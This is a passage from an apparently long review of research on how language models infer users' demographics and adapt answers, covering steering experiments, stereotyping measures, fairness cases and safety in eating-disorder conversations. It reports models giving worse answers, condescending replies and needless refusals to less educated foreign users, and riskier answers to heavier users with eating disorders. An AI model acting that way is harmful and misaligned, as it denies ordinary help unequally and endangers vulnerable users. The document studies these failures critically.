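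They also measured how much the films changed, by comparing embeddings of the plot summaries and by counting films associated with the group. Across 50 pairs of conversations, the highest of 80 correlations between the internal difference and the change in films was 0.87, in Llama 3 8B with hints that the user was Asian. For hints that the user was Black, the correlations with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. For hints that the user was White, which had no significant effect on the films, the correlations never exceeded 0.34.

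The correlation alone is weak evidence that the model infers anything about the user. Hints that change the text more would be expected to change both the activations and the films more, whatever the hints are about. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate demographic content from the topics that go with it, and they don't claim that the model first infers who the user is.

Their results for two attributes at once suggest that the internal signals for each attribute largely add together. With hints about both race and gender, the activation difference in Llama resembled a weighted sum of the differences for race and gender alone, with average weights of 0.84 and 0.80. Exact addition would give weights of 1. Across models and pairs of attributes, the weighted sums left roughly a third of the combined difference unexplained.

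With both sets of hints, the films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes, but this may not mean that the model uses combined signals differently. Any rewording of a conversation can change some of the films, and adding the two separate changes counts that effect twice. Suppose rewording alone produces a change of 0.10 and each set of hints adds another 0.10. The separate changes are then 0.20 each and sum to 0.40, while the combined change is 0.30, or 25% less, even though the effects of the hints add up exactly. When Yan and colleagues counted films matching the first attribute in each pair and accounted for the neutral answer, the average departure from simple addition was close to zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

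Race and gender did interact in some combinations. Llama increased the share of gender-stereotyped films by 14 percentage points for Asian women and for Black men, but by only 3 points for Black women. Black women's lists had the largest increase in films associated with race, and a list of five films has limited room for both kinds.

### Removing the signal or asking the model to ignore it

If the internal difference helps to cause the change in films, removing it should reduce the change. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for an attribute across conversations to get a single direction, v, then subtracted the part of each activation h that lay along it:

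h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the component exactly. Most of the headline results use α = 5, which reverses the component's direction and makes it four times as large. The value of α matters when comparing this method with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the attribute. The table shows the change in the share of films associated with race in Qwen3-8B.

| Hints in the conversation | Exact removal (α = 1) | Strong intervention (α = 5) | Prompt to ignore race |
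|---|---|---|---|
| Race and age | −5.9 points | −12.8 points | −4.9 points |
| Race and gender | −1.9 points | −9.2 points | −4.4 points |

The strong intervention clearly beat the prompt, but exact removal beat it only for race and age, and by a single point. Measured by the change in plots, the strong intervention was up to 9.2 times as effective as the prompt in this model. In Mistral 7B, the prompt to ignore race moved the films very slightly towards the stereotype.

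A control supports a causal role for the direction, because the share of race-associated films in Qwen's answers did not fall when Yan and colleagues made an equally large change along a random direction. The intervention also did not seriously damage the models' general abilities, as scores on a sample of the MMLU benchmark fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5 and 0.6 points at α = 1.

Removing an attribute's direction from the model was less successful at isolating that attribute. It significantly reduced films associated with the target attribute in seven of 18 tests, and films associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing the gender direction from Mistral cut gender-associated films by 17 points and barely changed race-associated films. In Qwen, removing the race direction also removed much of the effect of age.

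Even if the direction affects the answer, it may not represent the user's identity. After a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, the model might recommend films about Black Americans because it is continuing the subject, just as it might recommend *Jaws* after a mention of sharks. Removing the direction would suppress the films whether it represents the user's identity or the subject. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have the user ask for films on behalf of a neighbour who celebrates Kwanzaa, which would keep the subject but change whose identity it suggests.

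### When the evidence changes or conflicts

Real users don't always fit their profiles, and they sometimes share accounts or change their minds. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested one kind of conflict by having users state their group and then discuss items stereotypically associated with another group. Stating an identity reduced the influence of stereotypes but didn't always override it. In Gemma, the probe tended to predict the stereotyped group rather than the stated one for several kinds of user, including those who said they were White or non-binary. In Llama, it assigned the wrong gender to up to 38.6% of users in some combinations.

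Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by pushing the activations towards the stated group, after which the models also mentioned that group more often in their answers. But when a user had not stated a group, pushing the activations towards "no information" generally made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more. Correcting an inference therefore seems easier than preventing one, at least with this method.

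A stored profile can also conflict with what the user says now. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, put a profile such as "I like to play with my dolls" in the system prompt and had the user say the opposite. They scored each model from 0 (it always followed the user's statement) to 1 (it always followed the profile). The table covers longer conversations in which the model had used the profile correctly before the researchers introduced the conflict.

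| Model | Latest message contradicts profile | Earlier turns contradict profile | Both contradict profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The latest message had more influence than earlier turns in every model. The comparison is slightly uneven, because when only the earlier turns contradicted the profile, the latest message agreed with it. All four models followed the profile more often when the user phrased the contradiction as a question, such as "You know I don't like playing with dolls, right?"

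Koo and colleagues call siding with the user "sycophantic", but a low score could reflect sensible updating, since users are usually the best authority on their own tastes and a stored profile may be out of date. The experiment also used older or smaller models and tested preferences, not demographic attributes. A model that readily accepts a change of hobby might treat a contradiction about age or nationality differently.

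Two small, informal experiments tested what happens when the user seems to change. One used a probe for the user's age group in Llama 3.2 3B, with 48 synthetic conversations in each condition. When a new user announced the change, for example a mother taking over from her child, the probe's prediction switched almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two exchanges on average. But when the model had to name the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever was writing. The topic changed along with the user, in one case from dinosaurs to office memos, so the probe may have responded to the topic instead of the user's age.

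The other experiment gave models a system prompt that misdescribed the user. When told to be a friendly helper for young children, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its written reasoning that the user had adult concerns, including investment choices and maternity leave, but still explained them in childlike terms. The model did not act on its inference, although following the developer's instructions may have been reasonable. When the prompt misdescribed the user's expertise, the model sometimes did adapt. The experimenter completed only seven scenarios with this model, and the models that wrote and judged the scenarios often confused adapting to hints with granting an explicit request.

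## Accuracy for the individual and pull towards the group

A model can adapt its answers consistently across cues and still be wrong about the person. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom consumes 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200. A model given only their age, sex and race can't tell them apart. If it estimates 1,500 for both, whether those details come from a profile or a conversation, its estimates are consistent but off by 700 for each woman.

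To detect such errors, researchers need each person's own answers, so Zhong and colleagues used real respondents to the World Values Survey in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026). They conclude that profiles make models more accurate on average by leading them to treat each person as the typical member of their group. However, a model making the best possible guess from limited information would produce much of the same pattern.

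### The experiment and its measures

Seven models answered 55 questions for each of 1,000 respondents. Six were the open models from Zhong and colleagues' 2025 experiment, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the first condition, the models had no information about the user and answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. In the second, the prompt contained a profile with the user's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, a conversation about careers or investment replaced the profile. GPT-5 used the profile to play the user, and GPT-4.1-nano played the chatbot, for up to five rounds.

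The main measure of accuracy, value alignment accuracy, is the average correlation between a model's answers for a user and the user's own answers:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ r(m, h)

Here N is the number of users, m is the list of the model's 55 answers for one user, h is the list of that user's own answers, and r is the Pearson correlation. The sum runs over all users. A correlation of 1 means that the model's answers rise and fall from question to question in exact proportion to the user's.

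A model can score well on this measure without any information about the user. Some questions have four options and others ten, and the published formula doesn't put them on a common scale. Suppose a user answers three four-point questions with 3, 1 and 2, and three ten-point questions with 8, 4 and 6. A model that answers 2 to every four-point question and 6 to every ten-point question gets a correlation of 0.84, although its answers depend only on the number of options.

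The homogenization rate measures the pull towards the group. It is the share of users for whom

‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

where c is the group centroid and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists of answers. The centroid here consists of the median answer to each question among real respondents in the user's group. In other words, the rate counts the users whose group centroid is closer to the model's answers than to their own. The researchers calculated it separately for six attributes, such as age and education, and averaged the results.

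For comparison, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the user's group. That person was closer to the group's centroid than the user about 50% of the time, as symmetry predicts for two members of the same group. The researchers treat this rate as the human baseline and interpret a higher rate for the model as stereotyping.

They also ran the permutation test described earlier, shuffling the labels 10,000 times for each model and attribute. If the real homogenization rate exceeded 95% of the shuffled rates, they concluded that the pull depended on the users' actual groups.

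### Higher accuracy and a stronger pull

The table shows the results. The last column averages the two kinds of conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career conversation | Accuracy, investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
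| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, by 0.03 for GPT-5.1 and by as much as 0.27 for Llama-3.1-70B. With a profile, six models had a homogenization rate above 50%, and the highest was 83.2%. Five models passed the permutation test for all six attributes, while Qwen2.5-7B passed for three and Llama-3.1-8B for one.

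The models that did worst without user information gained the most from it. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.336 to 0.605, barely above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5-7B achieved by giving everyone the same answers. Even the best score with a profile, 0.617, is only 0.018 above Qwen's. Most of Llama's gain could therefore come from answering more like people in general rather than adapting to the particular user. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, which may have contributed. Giving the model a stranger's profile with the same instruction would separate these effects from the value of the user's own attributes.

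*Population Fidelity* (2026) also shows that a good accuracy score needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores demographics. It tested how well models predict the average answers of demographic groups. Predicting the survey's overall average for every group was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model and test condition.

### The argument that this is stereotyping

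Zhong and colleagues borrow their definition of stereotyping from social psychology, where it means applying a group's typical traits to a person regardless of evidence about that person. It doesn't have to involve hostility or intent. Their argument combines five observations:

- Profiles make most models more accurate on average.
- With a profile, the models' answers are closer to the group centroid than most real members' answers are.
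- In five models, the pull is stronger towards users' actual groups than towards randomly assembled ones.
- Qwen2.5-7B becomes less accurate with a profile and still moves 69.4% of users closer to their group, so a search for accuracy can't explain the pull.
- Conversations that contain the same attributes produce less pull, so the compact list of labels must be what triggers the stereotype.

They conclude that models respond to a profile by retrieving a prototype of the group, and that the gains in accuracy come from this rather than from modelling the individual.

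Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's answers for five age groups. The further apart two groups were in age, the more the answers tended to differ, with a rank correlation of 0.64 over the 10 pairs of groups. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest homogenization rate, showed no such pattern. The researchers regard GPT-5.1's pattern as further evidence of prototype retrieval, because if a model merely complied with the instruction to personalise, its answers would differ by a similar amount for every pair.

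This is weak support, because an accurate model should show the same gradient if the values of real age groups also differ more the further apart the groups are in age. The correlation is also uncertain. With 10 independent pairs, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and these pairs are not independent, since each age group appears in four of them.

### What a good guess would look like

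The homogenization rate has a more basic problem. When a model has only a user's demographics, the best guess is usually the middle of the group. Let μ be the group's average answer to a question and σ² the variance of its members' answers. If a model predicts p for everyone in the group, its expected squared error is

E[(h − p)²] = σ² + (μ − p)²

The first term is the variation within the group, which the model can't reduce without more information. The second is zero when the model predicts the group average. If the model instead gives a random member's answer, the second term averages σ², so the total error doubles. For the two women in the opening example, predicting 1,500 kilocalories gives an average squared error of 490,000. Guessing 800 or 2,200 at random is right half the time and wrong by 1,400 the other half, which gives 980,000.

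The same reasoning applies to the correlation that Zhong and colleagues used. The single list of answers that correlates best, on average, with the answers of a group's members is the average of their standardised answers. A model that maximised accuracy from a profile would therefore give answers close to the group's average and have a very high homogenization rate.

| Imaginary way of answering | Homogenization rate | Accuracy for the individual |
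|---|---|---|
| Reproduce each user's answers exactly | 0% | Perfect |
| Give the answers of a random group member | About 50% | Poor |
| Give every user the group centroid | Almost 100% | About as good as the group alone allows |
| Give everyone extreme answers | Almost 0% | Poor |

A model that answers like a randomly chosen member of the group would have a rate of 50%. That would be a suitable target for simulating a realistic population, but not for predicting what a particular user thinks. A low rate is ambiguous, because both a perfect model and a very bad one would have it. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile and also the lowest accuracy.

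Partial evidence about the individual would not remove the pull towards the group either. If a user's earlier answers suggest an unusually strong dislike of competition, the best prediction for a related question lies somewhere between the group average and an extreme answer. As long as some uncertainty remains, good predictions vary less from person to person than people's actual answers do.

The permutation test doesn't distinguish stereotyping from good prediction. Each shuffled group contains a random mix of people, so its centroid lies near the middle of the whole sample. A model passes if its answers are closer to the centroid of the user's real group than to those of the shuffled groups. An accurate model should pass, since real groups differ in their values.

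The test also doesn't show clearly how large the group effect is, because the paper reports z-scores, which are measured in standard deviations rather than percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B had an average z-score of 5.36. If the shuffled rates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, only about 5 points of its 83.2% would depend on the users' actual groups. The rest would come from the model's tendency to give moderate answers to all users.

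### Why conversations don't reveal the individual

When a conversation replaced the profile, the homogenization rate fell in all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the details in a conversation override the group prototype, and recommend that chatbots with a memory store a user's past interactions instead of demographic labels. But accuracy fell in most of the models, and it should have risen if they were adapting to the individual. Four of the seven were less accurate with either kind of conversation than with no information.

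GPT-5.1 shows the relationship most clearly.

| Information given to GPT-5.1 | Homogenization rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 80.8% | 0.613 |
| Investment conversation | 44.1% | 0.574 |
| Career conversation | 20.7% | 0.539 |

As the model's answers moved further from the group centroid, they resembled the user's own answers less.

The way the researchers made the conversations helps explain this. GPT-5 played each user based on the demographic profile, not the respondent's survey answers. When the simulated clerk from Serbia asks which short course will raise his pay fastest, GPT-5 has invented his impatience and ambition, and the real respondent may have neither. The conversation adds many personal details but no new information about the real person's values, so the best prediction is the same as it was with the profile. Details that move the model away from that prediction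 are more likely to make its answer worse.

The same problem affects Zhong and colleagues' test of conversation length, which cut the career conversations short for 200 users. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1% after one round, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after all five. DeepSeek-V3's rate declined more gradually to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70%. The researchers attribute the declines to accumulating evidence about the individual, because most demographic keywords appear in the first round while other content keeps growing. This may explain why the answers changed, but the evidence was invented, so it can't make the answers more faithful to the respondent.

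Another of the paper's measures, centroid pull, casts doubt on whether conversations weaken the pull at all. Centroid pull is the average difference between the model's distance from the centroid and the user's, and it was stronger with conversations than with profiles in five of the seven models. These results are also hard to reconcile with how often models were closer to the centroid than the user was. After conversations, Llama-3.1-8B was closer in only 19.5% of cases, yet it was 3.76 units closer on average over all cases. It would have to be at least 19 units closer on average in those 19.5% of cases, although no model's overall average reaches 10. Zhong and colleagues say the remaining compression no longer follows group boundaries, but this doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

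They checked the result on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of people's exchanges with chatbots. They tested four models and measured the distance between the answers and the centroids of the user's demographic groups.

| Model | Distance with profile | Distance with real conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.775 | 1.979 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.830 | 2.065 | 0.235 |
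| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.969 | 2.275 | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.190 | 2.234 | 0.044 |

The increase in distance from the group was statistically significant in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, so the effect is not limited to simulated users. Unlike the synthetic conversations, the ones with real users contain real evidence about the person, so some of the movement away from the group could be an improvement. But the check measured only distance from the group and did not include the participants' own answers to the survey questions, so it can't distinguish improvement from random errors, which would also have increased the distance.

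Zhong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the density of demographic keywords in the PRISM conversations and the distance from the centroid in any of five models. They take this as evidence that the amount of demographic information doesn't matter. But with at most 54 conversations per model, a correlation had to reach about 0.27 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

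### Errors that a best guess can't explain

Qwen2.5-7B provides the study's strongest evidence against a purely favourable interpretation. Its accuracy fell by 0.049 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.054) when it received a profile, while its answers were closer to the group centroid than 69.4% of users' own answers. The profile changed the model's answers and made them worse, whereas a model that used demographics well would have ignored the profile or improved on its default. Group stereotypes may not have caused all of the 69.4%, since the model passed the permutation test for only half of the attributes. Its homogenization rate without a profile would show how much of the pull was already there.

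Exaggerated differences between groups are also hard to defend as good guesses, because a model that gave each group its true centroid would reproduce the distances between groups in the human data. When given a profile, five of the seven models produced distances larger than the human ones, though Llama-3.1-70B's were only 3% larger. QwQ-32B exaggerated most, by 77%. GPT-5.1's distances were about 5% smaller than the human ones, so it had a high homogenization rate without exaggerating the differences between groups.

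The models also predict individual answers no better than simple statistics do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On questions from the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of individual answers correctly. Given the same demographics, models that gave a single answer predicted 17.0% to 24.9% correctly. On questions about American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table. A model's answers can therefore be closer to the group centroid than most members' answers are and still predict those members' answers badly.

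In the same experiment, models greatly exaggerated how much demographics affect opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Some of this exaggeration can occur because a model gives only its single best guess. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives the more common answer turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. But the models also exaggerated differences when they gave a probability for each option, which lets them express a small difference.

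A direct test of stereotyping would check whether a model follows a demographic label even when it has evidence about the person. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) gave 11 open models eight of a respondent's own survey answers, along with either that respondent's demographic record or a randomly chosen person's. It then compared groups by sorting the models' answers both by the profile in the prompt and by the respondents' real attributes.

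With the random profiles, the median model reproduced 36% of the real group differences in a Pew Research Center survey when researchers grouped the answers by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they grouped them by the respondents' real attributes. For example, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own investments outside retirement accounts than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The model produced a gap of 51 points between respondents whose prompts stated those incomes, but only 2 points between respondents who really had them.

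Following a profile is partly reasonable, because nothing the model was given showed that the profile belonged to someone else. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the language models with a statistical model that was fitted to other people's answers and given the same information. It also followed the false profiles, but it reproduced 27% of the differences by real attributes, more than twice the share reproduced by the median language model. This suggests that the eight answers contained evidence about the person that the language models largely failed to use. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical model, because it was fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question it was predicting.

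Language models also got some differences backwards. Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income. Seven of the 11 models reversed this difference, even when the prompt included the respondents' real religion. Reasonable caution about individuals cannot explain this error, because it is about the group itself.

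Wang and colleagues, unlike Chen, Zhu and Zheng, found that models mostly made groups look too similar. The median model's group differences were about a fifth of their real size. The two experiments used different questions, models and measures. Wang and colleagues also calculated group differences from answer probabilities, which avoids the inflation that single answers cause. A model can therefore rely heavily on the label and either exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups.

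### What a person's own answers add

The limits of a demographic profile come partly from the data and partly from the model. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two sources in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using the World Values Survey. They turned its questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and had models choose the statements that 800 held-out respondents would endorse. The models received demographic statements, 50 to 200 of the respondent's other value statements, or both.

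| Method | Correct, broad options | Correct, detailed options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among people with similar values | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on other respondents | 74.7% | 60.6% |

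The broad options record only which side a person takes, while the detailed ones also record how strongly. On the broad version, GPT-4o scored 60.6% with 50 of the person's statements and about the same with demographics alone. Adding demographics to the statements made no significant difference. But on the detailed version, GPT-4o did better with demographics alone than with 200 statements. The result therefore doesn't show that a model always makes better use of individual evidence than of a demographic profile.

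Predicting the most common answer worldwide was more accurate than GPT-4o in every condition. This supports the best-guess objection, since someone who knows nothing about a person can do well by predicting what most people say. But the last two rows show that individuals can be predicted much more accurately. On the broad version, finding people who had given similar answers raised accuracy by nearly 9 points over the worldwide majority, and training a small model raised it by almost 10. A person's statements therefore reveal more than GPT-4o's weak results suggest.

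Even more personal data doesn't guarantee much improvement. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built "digital twins" by giving a model a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. Average accuracy, measured as closeness on the answer scale, was 0.748 with the full data, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts alone, 0.734 with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The full data helped predict which people would give higher or lower answers than others, but the average correlation was still low, at 0.197 compared with 0.145 for demographics alone.

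In a small test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the user's profile along with short statements drawn from the user's own survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect that the model treated the statements as further signs of the user's group. They don't report accuracy for this condition, so it is unclear whether the answers became better or worse for the user.

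Training on a person's past judgments works better. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how individuals would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. In one version of the training, each text came with the rater's age, gender, race and education. In another, it came with an arbitrary identification number that let the model connect all the ratings from the same person.

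When the model predicted how people whose ratings were in the training data would rate new texts, the attributes improved its predictions on all five tasks. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes brought no substantial further gain. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, the attributes barely helped. This suggests that the model had not learned how age or education relates to judgments of politeness, since that knowledge should have carried over to new people.

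Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one, and found that knowing the attributes helped mainly with the unique raters. If only one person in the data is a Black woman over 70 with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can use it to recall how she rated other texts. The attributes brought no consistent gain for people who shared a profile with many others. An apparent benefit of demographics can therefore come from recognising individuals, which researchers can detect by testing on people who were not in the training data. All the raters lived in the United States, and the four attributes studied may not include the ones that matter most for these tasks.

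How useful demographics are also depends on the question. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) measured how much different kinds of information about a rater reduced a trained model's prediction error. Examples of the person's past ratings helped most. A short description of the person's values, written by another model from those ratings, kept more than 70% of the benefit. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing a person's political affiliation was highly informative.

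## When an answer ought to depend on who is asking

A chatbot should adapt its answer to a user's attribute only when that attribute changes what a good answer is. Adjusting a dose of medicine for the user's age is personalisation. Treating users differently because of an irrelevant attribute is bias, as when a chatbot recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same job and experience. Knowing a person's party helps a model predict that person's political opinions, but this isn't enough reason to answer Democrats and Republicans differently.

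Consistency across cues is desirable only when the answer should depend on the user's attributes. If the right dose differs between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old, a model should get it right whether the age appears in a profile or in a conversation. If the right salary is the same for both genders, the model's answer shouldn't vary with gender, and a gap that appears with every cue is worse than one that appears with a single cue because it affects more users. Even good personalisation will vary when some cues are weaker than others. "I am 75" states the user's age, while an old-fashioned first name only hints at it, so a model should adapt less to the name or ask the user's age.

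*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tests for whether a model should adapt to a background it has inferred, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy. The consequentialist test compares the good done by the adapted and unadapted answers, including who benefits and over what period. The deontological test is whether using the attribute breaks a law or regulation, for example on privacy or discrimination. The contractualist test is whether people would accept the practice after public discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented. The tests can conflict. For example, film suggestions based on a guess about race might please most users but fail the contractualist test because the users didn't know that the model was guessing.

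### Five hard cases

Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to have others, such as nausea, breathlessness or pain in the jaw or back. An answer to a woman might therefore reasonably stress these symptoms. But some men have them too, and a man with jaw pain and nausea should also be told to call an ambulance. The safest approach is to give everyone the full list and vary only the emphasis by sex.

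If a user asks what salary to aim for and gives the job, city, qualifications, years of experience and the employer's pay range, the answer should not depend on age or gender. If the user leaves out experience, age can partly substitute for it, so suggesting a higher figure to an older user may be reasonable. Predicting what the employer will offer is harder. If employers pay women less, an accurate prediction is lower for a woman, but a model that recommended the lower figure as her target would help preserve the pay gap.

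When an eight-year-old asks why the sky is blue, the answer should use short sentences and familiar words, and it should still be true. Age can also change the substance of an answer, as when a child asks how to buy alcohol. Education is a less reliable guide to reading level, since an adult who left school early may read widely, and someone with a doctorate may want tax rules in plain English.

If a user mentions loving Japanese films, a model has a reason to recommend more of them. But the remark is weak evidence that the user is Japanese, because people of any race may enjoy Japanese films or Mexican food, as Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. One way to check whether the model has assumed the user's race is to see how it answers when the same user asks about something unrelated, such as universities, where a taste for Japanese films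 should make no difference.

If a user states their political party, a model should take it into account when helping with a campaign speech, but should give the same figures as it would to anyone else when asked whether crime has fallen. Jin and colleagues tested a similar case by having users state a belief, such as that the Earth is flat, before asking about another subject, such as whether vaccination causes autism. They found that GPT-4 answered about 89% of the questions correctly after a true belief and 7 percentage points fewer after a false one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, by the company's own definitions. This suggests that one-sided answers are rare, but Democrats and Republicans could still get different facts in answers that each look balanced.

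### Worse answers for less educated and less fluent users

Bias is most obviously harmful when some users get wrong answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and nearly the same language. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

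| User | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude Opus (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, far more than for either attribute alone. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies, though it fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users in another set. Llama did badly with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so any personal text may have caused its losses.

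Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. When one of these users, a Russian villager named Alexei, asked which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Without the biography, it answered "nuclear". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users.

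In some of these replies, Claude seems to have misunderstood the task and played the user instead of answering him. One began with a stage direction about speaking "in simple, broken English" and continued, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The biographies made this mistake easy to make, since they were first-person caricatures ("my talkin' ain't always proper") placed directly before an exam question. A real user would still have received a useless answer, but we probably can't infer much about ordinary chats from the size of the effect.

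*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a later study, varied the fluency of real requests for writing help instead of using biographies. It produced 190,911 versions and collected answers from 34 open models. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, and overall quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. Matching the user's language can be good personalisation in an explanation, but it defeats the purpose in a cover letter, because a person with weak English may be asking for help in order to sound more fluent.

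An earlier test by Jin and colleagues had less uniform results. Seven models wrote essays from 518 exam prompts phrased in standard American English, African American English or the English of a second-language speaker, and an automatic scorer graded the essays. The paper reports a significant difference only for Alpaca, an early open model, but by the paper's own significance threshold, five of the other six models also had at least one. The direction of the differences varied between models, so the essays don't show a general disadvantage for either group.

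On most questions with a fixed answer, models' accuracy differs only modestly between users' stated identities. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 18 identities covering education, religion, race, work, age and gender. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy varied by up to 3.8 points between identities and differed from its mean by 0.9 points on average. The largest average difference from the mean in any test was 4.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on difficult general-knowledge questions. The rates at which models refused harmful requests differed from their means by an average of 0.4 to 0.8 points. Adding just "I was born in 1985" shifted Llama's accuracy by 2.1 points, so part of this variation may come from adding any detail about the user.

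### Safety in conversations about eating disorders

In some conversations a model has to adapt to keep the user safe. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. A typical question is how to lose 20 pounds in a month to reach a goal weight. Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B) answered each question alone and with each of 16 short biographies. Each biography gave two of three attributes: race, gender and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). Most biographies also mentioned an eating disorder.

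Claude graded every answer in seven categories of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping the user hide symptoms. In each category, an answer earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. Its safety score was its share of the 14 possible points.

Mentioning an eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 percentage points, although it lowered scores in the category for narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders. The models gave high-risk answers about twice as often when the prompt included no biography, even though the questions often contained the forum's jargon. They were therefore much better at responding to a disclosure than at recognising the danger from the question alone.

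When the questions were identical, Gemma's and GLM's answers scored about 15 points higher for users with a low BMI than for users with a high BMI, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. An answer loses roughly 15 points when it gets one level worse in two of the seven categories. Women received safer answers than men, and White users received safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 points. Wang and colleagues interpret this pattern as reflecting the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women.

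BMI is relevant here in a way that race is not. Being severely underweight is dangerous in itself, so extra caution towards a thin user makes sense. The problem is that the models protect heavier users less, even though these users asked the same questions and can also harm themselves by starving. Equal scores would be a poor goal if the models reached them by becoming less careful with thin users.

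The size of the gap is uncertain because Claude saw the biography when it graded the answer, and might itself associate risk with a low BMI. A clinician checked a sample of grades, but only for answers without a biography. Claude and the clinician gave the same grade 74% of the time. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did 18% of the time and higher 7% of the time.

### Names in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

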